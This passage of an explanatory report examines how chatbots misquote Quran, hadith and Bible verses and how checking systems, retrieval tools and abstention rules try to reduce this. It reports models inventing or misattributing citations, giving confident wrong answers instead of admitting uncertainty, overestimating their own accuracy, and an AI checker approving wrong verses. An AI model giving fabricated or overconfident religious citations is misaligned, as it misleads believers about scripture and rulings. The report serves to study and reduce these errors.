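*HUMAIN at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task 1* (Omayrah, Alkhereyf and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage method. First, GPT-4o copied each answer and put brackets around the verses and hadith. Models sometimes change a text as they copy it, so another program aligned the copy with the original to find where each quotation began and ended.

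In the second stage, HUMAIN's software removed the vowel signs and looked for the quotation in the reference texts. A verse passed if it was at least 90% similar to a real one. A hadith passed only if its exact words appeared in one of the collections.

The rule for verses lets small errors through. The software removes the vowel signs, so it can't detect a wrong one, and a long verse with one wrong word can still be 90% similar to the original. The rule would also miss ChatGPT's omission of *fa* from 18:15.

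In the third stage, the software looked for the right text, first by exact matching, then by the longest sequence shared with the quotation. A language model then ranked the candidates by meaning, which raised the score from 65.9% to 68.2%. One hard case was a nonsensical verse about someone being ill. The specialists' correction was 26:80, in which Abraham says that God heals him when he is ill, but the two texts share little more than the words for "when" and "ill". Omayrah and colleagues suggest that offering no correction might have been better. This is reasonable, because a user would gain little from a real verse that may not be the source of the model's text.

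*TCE at IslamicEval 2025* (ElKoumy, Allam and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for shared words and letters. In the Quran search, each word of the quotation counts as a vote for every verse that contains it. The hadith search compares short strings of letters, and rare strings count for more. The system joins adjacent verses, then shows GPT-4o the 20 best results one at a time. GPT-4o replies "True" or "False", and the system approves the quotation at the first "True". The prompt requires a word-for-word match for the Quran but allows small differences for hadith, the opposite of HUMAIN's approach.

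Both teams reported results on the same practice set of 247 quotations. HUMAIN's figures here are worked out from its published precision and recall:

| Mistake | HUMAIN | TCE |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a wrong verse (70 in the set) | About 8 | 19 |
| Rejected a correct verse (110) | About 8 | 1 |
| Approved a wrong hadith (30) | About 1 | 3 |
| Rejected a correct hadith (37) | About 9 | 1 |

HUMAIN's column is approximate, because these counts imply an overall accuracy of about 89%, while the team reports 84.6% elsewhere. Still, the two systems clearly made different mistakes. GPT-4o hardly ever rejected a genuine quotation, but it approved more than a quarter of the wrong verses, even when it had real verses to compare them with. HUMAIN's exact matching approved almost no wrong hadith but rejected about a quarter of the correct ones.

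TCE told GPT-4o to ignore vowel signs, although the competition counted wrong signs as errors. This instruction may explain some of the wrong verses GPT-4o approved. Seeing the signs still helped, since GPT-4o approved 31 wrong quotations instead of 22 when the team removed them from the texts. Stopping at the first "True" probably also led to more wrong approvals, because each candidate is another chance to approve a wrong quotation. If GPT-4o had an independent 1% chance of wrongly accepting each of 20 candidates, it would approve 18% of wrong quotations (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18).

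TCE's check was still useful. Before the check, 100 of the 247 quotations (40%) were wrong, compared with 22 of the 167 that the system approved (13%). A user who was shown only approved quotations would see far fewer errors, though 13% is a lot for scripture.

### How errors compound

A checker can fail at any step, and the failures add up. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong quotations. The software finds 90% of them, correctly judges 90% of those to be wrong, and repairs 70% of the ones it has judged to be wrong:

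0.90 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 0.57

About 57 of the 100 end up right. The software never finds 10 of the others, approves 9, and flags 24 without repairing them.

These figures are illustrative. The calculation assumes that each rate applies to the quotations that reach that step, and that 70% of those flagged have a correct text the software can find. IslamicEval's scores can't simply replace these figures, because each subtask used different answers, the teams received the quotations already marked for validation and correction, and most of the wrong quotations had no correct text. Accuracy also covers genuine quotations, which are easier to judge. TCE's accuracy on the practice set was 90%, but it caught only 78% of the wrong quotations. With 78% as the second rate, only 49 of the 100 end up right.

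Removing quotations is easier than repairing them. Deleting everything the software flagged would remove 81 of the 100 wrong quotations, but it would also remove some genuine scripture and, with a rule like HUMAIN's, a lot of genuine hadith. The systems in the competition had to give a verdict on every quotation. *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, by Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, adds the option of abstaining when several models disagree.

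### Why hadith are harder to check

Collections often preserve the same hadith in several wordings, because early transmitters sometimes passed on the meaning of a saying rather than its exact words. In one report in Muslim's collection, the Prophet says that when a thorn or anything worse hurts a believer, God takes away some of the believer's sins. In another, he says that God raises the believer a degree or takes away a sin. TCE's prompt used these two reports as an example of an acceptable match.

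Both versions are genuine, so a checker that rejected either would be wrong. But a checker that accepts the second only because it resembles the first could also accept an invented reward. Ghiyath's forgery about pigeons differed from the real hadith by only two words, "or wing", and a lenient checker might well approve it. A strict checker with every known version in its database would handle both cases better, but someone has to collect and compare those versions first.

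The result of a check also depends on which books it uses. IslamicEval's specialists checked hadith against the six best-known Sunni collections, so a genuine report could have counted as wrong if it appears only in another book, such as Ahmad ibn Hanbal's large collection.

A checker also needs to show the hadith's grade and the name of the scholar who gave it. Ibn Majah's collection is one of the six canonical Sunni collections, but critics grade many of its reports as weak. Users could take a green tick beside a weak report to mean that the Prophet said it. *Ansari* (2026), a paper about an Islamic chatbot, counts a paraphrase that loses its chain of transmission as a substantive error, even if it sounds right.

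### When the words are genuine but the answer is wrong

A program that searches only for the quoted words can confirm that a passage exists, but it won't catch a wrong reference. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) gives two examples from an evaluation of Islamic answers. One answer cited the verse against coercion in religion as 2:62, but it is 2:256. Another cited "To you your religion, to me mine" as 29:46. Those words come from 109:6, and 29:46 is about how to argue with Jews and Christians.

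A chatbot can also attribute a quotation to the wrong speaker. In Ziani's tests, one credited the prophet Hud with a prayer that the Quran gives to the prophet Shu'ayb (7:89). The model checking the answer accepted the attribution, perhaps because the prayer would suit either prophet.

A chatbot may also cite a real source that does not support its claim. One answer in *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* stated that Muslims must decide to offer the Eid sacrifice before the first day of the month of Dhul-Hijjah, and cited an article on a well-known fatwa website. The article exists, but it contains no such requirement.

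Relevance is difficult even for experts to judge. In IslamicEval's other task, systems had to find passages in the Quran and an abridged version of al-Bukhari's collection that answered a question. Three specialists independently rated each candidate passage. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.28 for the Quran and 0.24 for hadith. The organisers had written detailed guidelines and tested them beforehand, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. When specialists disagree, software that can reliably match a quotation to its source still can't establish with certainty that the verse answers the question.

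### HalluTruthQA and HalluScoring 2026

Two linked projects from 2026 test whether a system can also pick the correct answer. For *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 Arabic questions, a quarter of them about Islam, and answers from the small Arabic model Fanar. Experts marked the exact words that were wrong in those answers and wrote six possible answers to each question, only one of them correct.

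Fanar made at least one mistake in 49.7% of its answers about Islam, though many of these answers were partly right. When asked which chapter of the Quran has two places where readers prostrate, Fanar correctly named chapter 22 but gave the verses as 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77.

Most of the mistakes in history and science were wrong facts, such as a date or a number, but 61% of the marked errors in the Islamic answers concerned evidence, such as a citation that didn't match the claim or a statement credited to the wrong source. Someone who checked only whether Fanar's conclusion was right would miss many of these evidence errors.

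The questions about Islam then became part of a competition with 13 teams, described in *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026). A system first had to say whether Fanar's answer contained a hallucination, then choose the correct answer from the six options. Half of the score was the F1 for detecting hallucinations, and the other half was the share of questions on which the system got both steps right.

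The best team, Anhnamxtanh, scored 88.2% on the Islamic questions, compared with 66.2% for the organisers' baseline. Its system accepts a chatbot's answer if the option the answer most resembles is also the one the model works out to be true. When systems had to judge the answer before seeing the options, the team still scored 85.9%.

The organisers banned searching and allowed only models with up to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so these scores don't show how well a system could check an answer against a source. The systems also chose from six options that included the right answer, which they wouldn't have in ordinary use. Another task in the competition, covering several subjects, gave systems only the question and the answer, and tested them on questions that tend to make models hallucinate. The best system gave a hallucinated answer a higher suspicion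 score than a sound one about 77% of the time, compared with 76% for the organisers' best baseline and 50% for guessing.

Ziani reports a higher combined score of 91.2% on the Islamic questions, but it is not in the official results. His training data included 600 questions from HalluTruthQA, and his evaluation also used 600. If these were the same questions, the score partly reflects what the model had memorised.

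Ziani's examples are more informative than the score. Fanar named Anas ibn Malik as the last of the Prophet's companions to die, but the answer key lists Abu al-Tufayl. Ziani's model correctly flagged Fanar's answer as a hallucination, then chose Anas ibn Malik from the six options. Because a model can detect an error without identifying the right answer, a chatbot that withdraws a false claim may replace it with another, or even repeat it.

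### Checking a quotation by hand

A reader can make the same checks as these programs, and will often do it better for a single quotation. The first step is to look up the reference in a recognised edition, without relying on the chatbot's version or a page of collected quotations. IslamicEval's specialists copied verses from King Saud University's online Quran and hadith from Dorar, an online hadith encyclopedia. A printed Quran works just as well. For the Bible, a website with several translations side by side shows whether any has the chatbot's wording. SuttaCentral has early Buddhist texts with their collection names and numbers.

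Next, the reader should compare the wording from beginning to end, because the most convincing errors are small. Someone who can't read Arabic can compare the meaning with a published translation. This will expose a false verse about inheritance but not a dropped letter, so anyone who plans to print or recite the verse should have an Arabic reader check it. Reading the verses before and after also helps, because they may show that the speaker or subject is not the one the quotation suggests.

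If the words aren't at the cited reference, they may be elsewhere in the source. A search for "To you your religion" finds the words within seconds at 109:6, not at 29:46, the verse the chatbot cited. For a hadith, searching for two or three unusual words works better than pasting the whole sentence, because the collection may word it differently. A search for "thorn" and "believer", for example, should bring up both versions of that hadith.

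The reader of a hadith then has to check its grade and who gave it. Sunni scholars generally accept the reports in al-Bukhari and Muslim as sound. In other collections the grade can vary by report, and scholars sometimes disagree about it. If the chatbot calls a hadith sound but names no scholar, the reader should look for the grade separately.

Asking another chatbot to confirm the quotation is a poor substitute for these checks, given how many wrong verses GPT-4o approved. If a reader has searched the right collection for the key words and still can't find the passage, it is safest not to repeat it as scripture. A hadith or a saying of the Buddha could still be in a book the reader hasn't searched, but until somebody finds it there, the chatbot's answer is the only evidence that it exists.

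## Retrieving the text instead of recalling it

Checking quotations after a chatbot has written them catches only some of the errors. Developers can also give the model the real text before it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a chosen collection, such as the Quran or a set of fatwas, and adds the passages it finds to the user's question. In *Mitigating LLM hallucinations*, small models that could hardly ever quote a Quranic verse exactly from memory usually got it right with a lookup tool.

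Religious products differ in how much they let the model write after the search. Some show only scripture. Others let the model comment, but require it to fetch each verse from a database by chapter and verse number. Many let it write the whole answer from the retrieved passages. Each approach can fail, for example when a user asks for a verse on grief.

### How software finds a verse

The simplest way to retrieve a passage is to search for a word. In the King James Version, a search for "grief" finds Genesis 26:35, where Esau's wives are "a grief of mind" to his parents. It misses Psalm 34:18, about the LORD being near the broken-hearted, because the verse doesn't contain the word.

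Newer software compares meanings. An embedding model turns the question and every verse into long lists of numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The software then compares the question's list, **q**, with each verse's list, **v**:

similarity = (**q** · **v**) / (‖**q**‖ × ‖**v**‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. Verses close in meaning to the question should score near 1 and unrelated ones much lower. The software returns the verses with the highest scores.

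Searching with an embedding model is better than matching words, but still unreliable on the Quran. In *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) tested an embedding model on IslamicEval's task of finding passages that answer a question. It beat keyword search but scored only 0.138 out of 1. If a question has one right passage, the measure gives 1 for ranking it first, 1/2 for second, 1/5 for fifth and nothing for leaving it out of the top five. A system that ranked the right passage first for 14% of questions and missed it for the rest would score about the same.

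IslamicEval's specialists often disagreed about which passages were relevant, so the search was probably somewhat better than its score. A request for a verse on grief is also easier than most, because many verses would do. But a model that answers from retrieved text depends on the search, which may return ten passages that don't answer the question.

### Search that returns only scripture

YouVersion uses AI to choose Bible passages but not to write the reply. According to *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?*, someone who searches its app for comfort in grief gets more suitable passages than a keyword search would find, and the answer comes directly from the Bible text. The model doesn't generate the verses, so it can't invent one or change its wording.

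YouVersion built a prototype of a Bible chatbot several years ago, but its leaders weren't convinced that it was reliable. Gruenewald, the founder, says that many people treat AI as an oracle and that users often give spiritual authority to whatever appears in a Bible app. Christianity Daily's *AI Models Misquote Scripture 15% to 60% of the Time* adds that open-ended systems can produce answers an organisation wouldn't want to endorse. In an interview reported by Christian Today, Gruenewald said YouVersion would fully adopt AI only if it felt "very confident that it can be done safely".

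A Bible publisher's authority is a good reason for it to be stricter than OpenAI. People who see a false verse in ChatGPT may wonder where it came from, but in a Bible app they would reasonably assume it was in the Bible.

A search can still return a genuine verse that misleads. Job 5:18 says that God wounds and binds up, and that his hands heal, which sounds suitable for a mourner. The speaker is Eliphaz, one of the friends who insist that Job's suffering must be deserved. At the end of the book, God tells Eliphaz that he and his friends have not spoken rightly. The verse alone doesn't show this context, though a reader who opens the whole chapter may notice it.

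Search alone also can't answer most of what people ask. Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026), in *Fanar-Sadiq*, sorted 705 questions that people had put to an Islamic assistant in Qatar. Fewer than 5% were requests for Quranic text, while 31% were requests for a ruling and 17% were about dividing an inheritance.

### Chatbots that fetch verses by reference

A general chatbot can use a scripture database through a connector, which is software that lets the model send requests to an outside service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. Tarteel, a Quran app, offers a connector for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Glama, a directory of connectors, lists nine tools for it, including translations, commentary, recitation playlists and prayer times. One tool shows where else in the Quran a verse's phrases appear, which could help a model avoid confusing near-identical verses.

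Suppose someone with this connector asks for a verse to send to a friend whose father has died. The model might choose 2:156, which contains the words Muslims say on hearing of a death, "We belong to God, and to Him we return". It sends the chapter and verse number to Tarteel, receives the text, and writes a short message around it.

This can fail in three ways. The model may answer from memory without calling the tool. It may call the tool with the wrong verse number and get a real verse about something else. Or it may change a word when it copies the verse into its message. A stricter design prevents the copying error by having the model write only a tag such as "2:156", which ordinary software then replaces with the verse.

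quran.ai, another Quran connector, tries to prevent all three failures with written instructions. *Grounding Rules for quran.ai MCP* forbids the model to quote, translate or explain the Quran from memory. It has to search for a verse if it isn't sure of the reference, and fetch a published commentary before saying what a verse means. If commentators disagree, it must name each view and its source.

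Some of the rules address mistakes that are easy to miss. For example, if a search returns a range such as 2:155–157, the model has to fetch all of it before interpreting it. The verse on grief, 2:156, starts mid-sentence, and the verse before it says that God will test people with loss, including loss of life, and promises good news to those who are patient.

Every answer about the Quran must also end with a label showing whether its content came from the database. But the model writes the label, so a model that fails to follow the other rules could also label an ungrounded answer as grounded. Bukhari GPT and Amin al-Maktaba both failed to follow instructions of this kind. The label is most useful when the chat program also displays the model's requests to the database, because the user can then check the label against them.

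Similar tools exist for the Bible. ROAST, which tracks ChatGPT apps, lists one from YouVersion that displays passages in more than 2,000 versions and compares translations side by side. YouVersion therefore supplies text to a chatbot even though it won't run an open-ended one itself. This fits Gruenewald's concern about authority, since any commentary appears in ChatGPT and not in the Bible app. But a correct verse from YouVersion can still appear next to an explanation that YouVersion has never seen.

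For Jewish texts, Sefaria, an online library, offers a connector that lets chatbots search its collection and retrieve passages, commentaries and cross-references. Sefaria overpromises when it tells users they "can be sure" of a precise answer if they ask Claude or ChatGPT what the medieval commentator Rashi says about Genesis 1:6. The connector can supply Rashi's exact words, but the chatbot may still summarise them badly or mix in another commentator's view. Users also need a paid ChatGPT or Claude account to connect it, which excludes the many people who use the free versions.

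Nobody seems to have published a test of these chatbots with and without their connectors. Connectors will probably improve exact wording most for small models, since the best models already quote well-known verses correctly.

### Which edition the software retrieves

A database has to contain a particular edition, and copyright often limits the choice. API.Bible, which supplies Bible text to developers, includes public-domain and Creative Commons versions in its starter plan, plus up to three licensed ones. A small church that builds a free chatbot may therefore end up with the King James Version. A mourner who asks for a comforting verse would then get archaic wording, such as the LORD being "nigh unto them that are of a broken heart".

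Access to Bible text is getting easier. YouVersion (2026) announced in March that ministries, Bible organisations and developers could use its Bible technology for free. Biblica, which owns the NIV copyright, lets licensed AI products display limited quotations but not create new translations or adaptations. A chatbot with licensed text has little need to reconstruct the NIV from memory, which can produce a mixture of translations such as "one and only begotten Son".

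Editions matter for the Quran too. The sample label in the quran.ai rules names the Arabic edition "ar-simple-clean". If this is the text without vowel signs that other Quran websites publish under a similar name, it is fine for searching but a poor choice for reciting aloud.

### Fanar-Sadiq

The Qatar Computing Research Institute built Fanar-Sadiq around its own language model, Fanar, to answer questions about Islam in Arabic and English. People have used Fanar-Sadiq about 1.9 million times in less than a year. Aftina, an earlier system for drafting fatwas, also retrieves texts and reorders the search results before a model writes the draft. Abbas and colleagues argue that such systems treat too many different questions the same way. A request for the exact words of a verse, a question about fasting and an inheritance case need different methods.

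Fanar-Sadiq therefore starts by sorting each question into one of nine types. A language model chooses the type and gives a confidence score. If the score is below 0.5 or the output is unusable, the software compares the question with stored examples instead. This method sorted 90.1% of the test questions correctly, about six more questions than GPT-5 without examples (89.3%). About one question in ten still went to the wrong tool. For instance, an inheritance question could go to the part that writes freely about Islamic law instead of the calculator.

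Small differences in wording change what a grieving user gets:

- "What does 2:156 say?" leads to a database lookup, which returns the verse exactly as stored.
- "What does the Quran say about grief?" leads to a search for relevant verses and other documents. The model then writes an explanation and cites the verses it used.
- "What should I say when someone dies?" leads to a collection of prayers. The software finds up to five matching occasions, a model picks the right ones, and the user gets the stored Arabic, translation and source without any rewriting.

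For a ruling, the software retrieves up to 12 documents by default from a collection of Quranic verses, hadith, law books, fatwas and articles. Abbas and colleagues give the size of the collection as more than 50,000 documents in one place and more than 500,000 in another. The model can fetch a verse while writing instead of paraphrasing it from memory. It has to state the scope of the ruling, separate the ruling from the evidence, and put a numbered tag after each claim. Software then turns the tags into a list of references.

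The tags largely prevent invented sources, because each number should lead to a document that the software retrieved, but they don't show that the document supports the sentence. The protection is also weaker for hadith than for the Quran, and Abbas and colleagues list better checking of hadith quotations as future work.

Fixed rules handle the arithmetic. For zakat, the yearly charity that Muslims owe on their wealth, the model extracts the amounts from the question and a calculator applies 2.5% to savings above a threshold:

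threshold = the lower of (85 g × gold price) and (595 g × silver price)

Suppose gold costs $130 a gram and silver $2. The gold threshold is then $11,050 and the silver one is $1,190, so someone with $5,000 owes $125 by the silver standard and nothing by the gold one. Fanar-Sadiq always uses the lower threshold, following scholars who prefer it because it benefits the poor. Other scholars measure cash against gold. The calculator's arithmetic is exact, but the result depends on a choice that the person paying may not know about.

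The inheritance calculator shows disagreement more openly. When the schools of law differ, it gives their results side by side, for example the Hanafi division and the majority's. Abbas and colleagues compared it with fatwas from the website IslamWeb, using GPT-5 to judge whether the shares matched. The calculator agreed with 802 of 883 (91%). In a second run, which extracted and judged the cases differently, it agreed with 747 of 884 (85%). The agreement rate is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, and some of the mismatches may be GPT-5's mistakes.

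The main results compare the whole system with Fanar alone and with two leading models of the time:

| Test | Fanar alone | Fanar-Sadiq | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions about Islam | 48.2% | 65.4% | 51.2% | 56.6% |
| Fatwa questions | 44.5% | 65.1% | 63.6% | 67.0% |
| Islamic culture, multiple choice | 72.5% | 85.5% | 82.3% | 84.4% |
| Islamic ethics, multiple choice | 83.2% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
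| Inheritance, multiple choice | 63.5% | 72.2% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Average | 62.4% | 76.5% | 77.1% | 79.6% |

Fanar improved on every test, by 14 points on average and by more than 20 on fatwa questions. This is the best evidence here that a model gives better religious answers with sources and tools than without them. It's unclear how much of the gain came from retrieval, because Abbas and colleagues don't report results without the calculators or the sorting step.

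The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is less informative. Neither had tools, retrieval or web search, so the table can't show whether Fanar-Sadiq would beat them if they had the same sources. Fanar-Sadiq has its clearest lead on the test of open questions, which four of the researchers behind it also helped to create. Even on that test, more than a third of its answers weren't correct.

Fanar-Sadiq scored 22 points below Gemini on inheritance, which looks strange because only Fanar-Sadiq had a calculator. Abbas and colleagues suggest that it may compute the right shares and then pick the wrong option from the list. That mistake would matter little to a real family, which gets the shares and not a list of options. But the score would also be lower if the system sent cases to the wrong tool or misread who the heirs are, and those mistakes would matter a lot.

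Users rated 6,441 answers and liked 77% of them. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, since people who don't notice an invented source may well like the answer.

### Searching more than once

In ordinary RAG, the software searches once and the model answers from the results. In agentic RAG, the model can read the results, search again, fetch a particular verse and revise its answer. Suppose a user wants words from the Quran for a bereaved friend. A first search for grief might return 12:86, where Jacob, mourning for Joseph, says he complains of his grief only to God. An agentic system could recognise that another verse might suit the friend better, search for patience after a loss, and find 2:155–157.

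Bhatia and colleagues built such a system on a database of about 6,000 separate verses and tried it with three small models, Fanar 9B, ALLaM 7B and Qwen3 4B. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* describes the test, which used 3,810 questions in Arabic and English, each with one short correct answer. The models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and they could decline to answer. According to Abbas and colleagues, repeated searching significantly reduced hallucination compared with a single search. The researchers had first trained the models on Islamic material, so a developer who only adds repeated searches to an ordinary chatbot may see a smaller improvement.

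### Tests that don't isolate retrieval

Two other studies are weaker evidence about retrieval than they seem. In *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Quranic Studies*, Khalila, Nasution and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open models passages from a book about the names, themes and virtues of the Quran's chapters, not from the Quran itself. The test covered only 20 of the 114 chapters. People with knowledge of Quranic studies scored the answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, meaning how well each answer kept to the retrieved text.

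Khalila and colleagues conclude that retrieval significantly improved the answers, but they never ran the models without it, and they leave that comparison to future work. They did find that models differ greatly in how well they use retrieved text. Llama 3.2 3B scored 4.62 for faithfulness and the much larger Llama 3 70B scored 4.57, while the tiny Llama 3.2 1B scored 1.38. All the published averages match a whole-number total divided by 21, so each model probably received 21 ratings. If so, the 3B and 70B models differ by only one point on one answer, which is too little to show that the 3B model is better. The 1B model's score is far too low to be due to chance.

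The other study, *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, asked three chatbots for essays on 50 topics from Islamic blogs. Ansari AI is an Islamic chatbot that adds Quran and hadith search to GPT-4o and Claude. The version of Fanar in this test was a small model with its own retrieval, and GPT-4o was the general chatbot for comparison. OpenAI's o3 model checked the references and scored the essays from 1 to 5:

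| Chatbot | Islamic accuracy | Citations | Average of all six criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.38 | 3.90 |
| Ansari AI | 3.68 | 3.32 | 3.79 |
| Fanar | 2.76 | 1.82 | 3.04 |

On these scores, the two specialised chatbots were no better than the general one. But when another AI judge compared the three essays on each topic side by side, it rated Ansari AI the most accurate on 42 of 50 topics. Because the two methods gave different results, the study doesn't establish which chatbot is more accurate. Fanar's low scores may also reflect its size more than retrieval. It had 9 billion parameters and could handle only about 4,000 tokens at once, which left little room for sources when writing a long essay.

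Law and medicine provide some evidence from outside religion. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* cites research in which general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions, while commercial research tools with retrieval did so on more than 17% or more than 34%, depending on the product. In medicine, the sources cited by GPT-4 with retrieval did not support about 30% of its statements. Retrieval seems to remove many errors in these fields too, but not nearly all.

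### Problems that remain after retrieval

Mouhoub calls retrieval a design requirement for Islamic AI, because people expect answers about Islam to rest on evidence. He notes that models still make errors even when given the evidence.

Some errors occur because a search finds only part of the evidence. Al-Bukhari's collection includes a report that the dead suffer because their relatives weep for them. It also records that Aisha, the Prophet's wife, rejected this and quoted the Quran's statement that no soul bears another's burden. In another report, the Prophet himself weeps over his dying son. If a search for hadith on grief returned only the first report, the model would have an accurate quotation from a respected source, and might then tell a grieving daughter that her tears are hurting her father.

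A database can also contain weak hadith. Abbas and colleagues call Fanar-Sadiq's hadith "authenticated" in one place, but elsewhere describe them as the six major collections, some of which include many weak reports. The details they list for each retrieved document include its author, category and relevance score but not a grade for authenticity, so the model may have no way to warn the user that a hadith is weak.

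A collection can be accurate and still represent only one part of a religion. Fanar-Sadiq's inheritance calculator follows Sunni law. For the man who leaves a wife, both parents and four daughters, it would reduce everyone's share and give the wife 1/9. Twelver Shia jurists reject that method and take the whole shortfall from the daughters, so the wife keeps her full 1/8. Abbas and colleagues say clearly that the calculator is Sunni, but a Shia widow who asks a chatbot about "Islamic inheritance" may not know to check. One answer in *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* has a similar fault within Sunni Islam. It gave the majority view, that the Eid sacrifice is recommended but not obligatory, without mentioning that Hanafi jurists consider it a duty.

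A model's answer can also go further than the passage supports. Fanar wrote that Quran 2:282 gives men and women equal standing as witnesses. The verse is about recording debts, and it asks for two men or, if two men aren't available, one man and two women. The link in Fanar's answer led to 65:2, a verse about divorce that also tells Muslims to call two just witnesses. The AI checker dismissed that verse as unrelated, but a search for verses about witnesses could easily return it.

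The quran.ai rules are meant to limit this kind of overreach. If a user asks whether they can take Adderall while fasting, a question no classical commentator discusses, the model must add a note that its answer includes its own reasoning and isn't a scholarly ruling. The note is accurate, but the user still has to decide whether to take the pill.

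## Declining to answer and referring people to a human

When a chatbot finds no ruling on Adderall, it could also say it doesn't know. Muslim jurists have long respected that answer. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) quotes a proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has amassed half of knowledge. According to a well-known story, Malik ibn Anas, the eighth-century founder of the Maliki school, gave that answer to 32 of 48 questions.

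Chatbots rarely decline to answer. On the test of Islamic law by Elmahjub and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 3.66% of the questions, slightly more than other models, but hallucinated on about 19%. Elmahjub and colleagues call this severe miscalibration, because the models answered far more questions than their knowledge justified.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guessing to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from text, and some of the facts in that text follow no pattern. For example, a model can't work out a hadith's number in al-Bukhari's collection from the wording of the hadith.

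Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. If half the statements are true and half are random errors, then roughly:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

A model that misjudges whether statements are correct 10% of the time should get at least about 20% wrong when it writes its own, provided the possible wrong answers far outnumber the right ones, as they do for hadith numbers. For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate after initial training should be at least the share of facts that occur only once in the training data. If a fifth of hadith references occurred only once, the model would get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Famous verses such as John 3:16 occur too often for this to matter.

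A model could still learn to admit what it doesn't know, but later training and testing discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions with four options each. If it guesses the other 40, it will get about 10 of them right and score 70, while a model that says "I don't know" to those 40 will score 60. If the test took off a point for each wrong answer, the model that guesses would score only 40, and the other would still score 60.

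Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Some tests of religious knowledge have the same flaw. IslamicMMLU, for instance, required a letter choice for every question, so a model could not raise its score by declining to answer.

Human feedback can make the problem worse. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters tend to prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A plausible invention can therefore get a higher rating than "I don't know."

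Asking a model to answer only if it knows is not enough to stop it from inventing an answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, "if you know". It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Ordinary software can store the whole Quran and return any verse exactly, so the proof matters less for scripture. A model that always answered "I don't know" would also never hallucinate, but nobody would use it. The paper also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right. If this holds for religious questions, developers could use those estimates to decide when a chatbot should decline to answer.

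### Four ways to hold back

Suppose a Muslim woman writes that her husband said "I divorce you" three times during an argument. She asks whether they are still married and which hadith settles it. A cautious chatbot could respond in four ways:

| Response | What it could tell her | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the topic | It doesn't answer religious questions. | She learns nothing and may ask a less careful chatbot. |
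| Decline to quote | It can explain the issue but can't confirm the wording of any hadith. | The explanation may still be wrong. |
| State the disagreement | Most classical Sunni jurists count three divorces, but Ibn Taymiyya counted one. Extreme anger may also matter. | She still doesn't know which view applies to her. |
| Refer her to someone | A qualified scholar should hear the details, and a domestic abuse service can help if she feels unsafe. | She may have no scholar she can reach or trust. |

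A good answer could combine everything in the table except the refusal. Of these options, declining to quote addresses invented scripture most directly, because the chatbot leaves out only the words it is likely to get wrong. But the chatbot can also invent a paraphrase. If it writes that the Prophet disapproved of something and gives no quotation, the person asking has even less to check.

### When an answer is worth the risk

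A simple rule shows when a chatbot should answer. Let a right answer be worth 1, silence 0 and a wrong answer −c, and let p be the chance that the answer is right. On average, answering is worth:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p − c(1 − p)

This is better than silence if it is above 0, which means:

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the chatbot should answer only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right. The threshold is 50% if the harm and the good are equal, and 99% if the harm is 99 times as great. Under the usual scoring of tests, a wrong answer loses no points, so a guess is always worth making.

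Kalai and colleagues propose adding this rule to the instructions of existing tests. They would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, which is the same formula rearranged. For a threshold of 75%, they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.

The choice of c is a value judgement, so two developers could agree about a model's accuracy and still disagree about whether to let it quote the Bible. Suppose a model quotes 85% of Bible verses correctly, the most that Gruenewald reports for any model. If c is 3, quoting is worth 0.40 on average, so the model should quote. If c is 9, quoting is worth −0.50, so it shouldn't.

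People will also set c differently for different mistakes. A misplaced comma in a verse on a birthday card does little harm, but an invented verse about inheritance could deprive a widow of part of her share. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm, but because the harm varies with the question and the user, they prefer to state a threshold openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

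In Islam, it also matters who answers. Atif and colleagues cite a hadith in which a jurist who makes a sincere effort receives a reward even if he gets the ruling wrong. This encourages qualified scholars to answer hard questions. Atif and colleagues doubt that the same applies to AI, which can imitate a jurist's answer but perhaps not his intention or effort. A Muslim could therefore reasonably want a chatbot to decline a question that a scholar should answer, even if both are equally likely to be right.

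The rule also needs an accurate estimate of p. If a model puts its chance of being right at 95% but is right only 80% of the time, then with c at 9 its answers seem to be worth 0.50 each but are actually worth −1.00. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Developers can test for this by giving a model different thresholds and checking whether it makes fewer mistakes as the threshold rises.

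### FiqhQA

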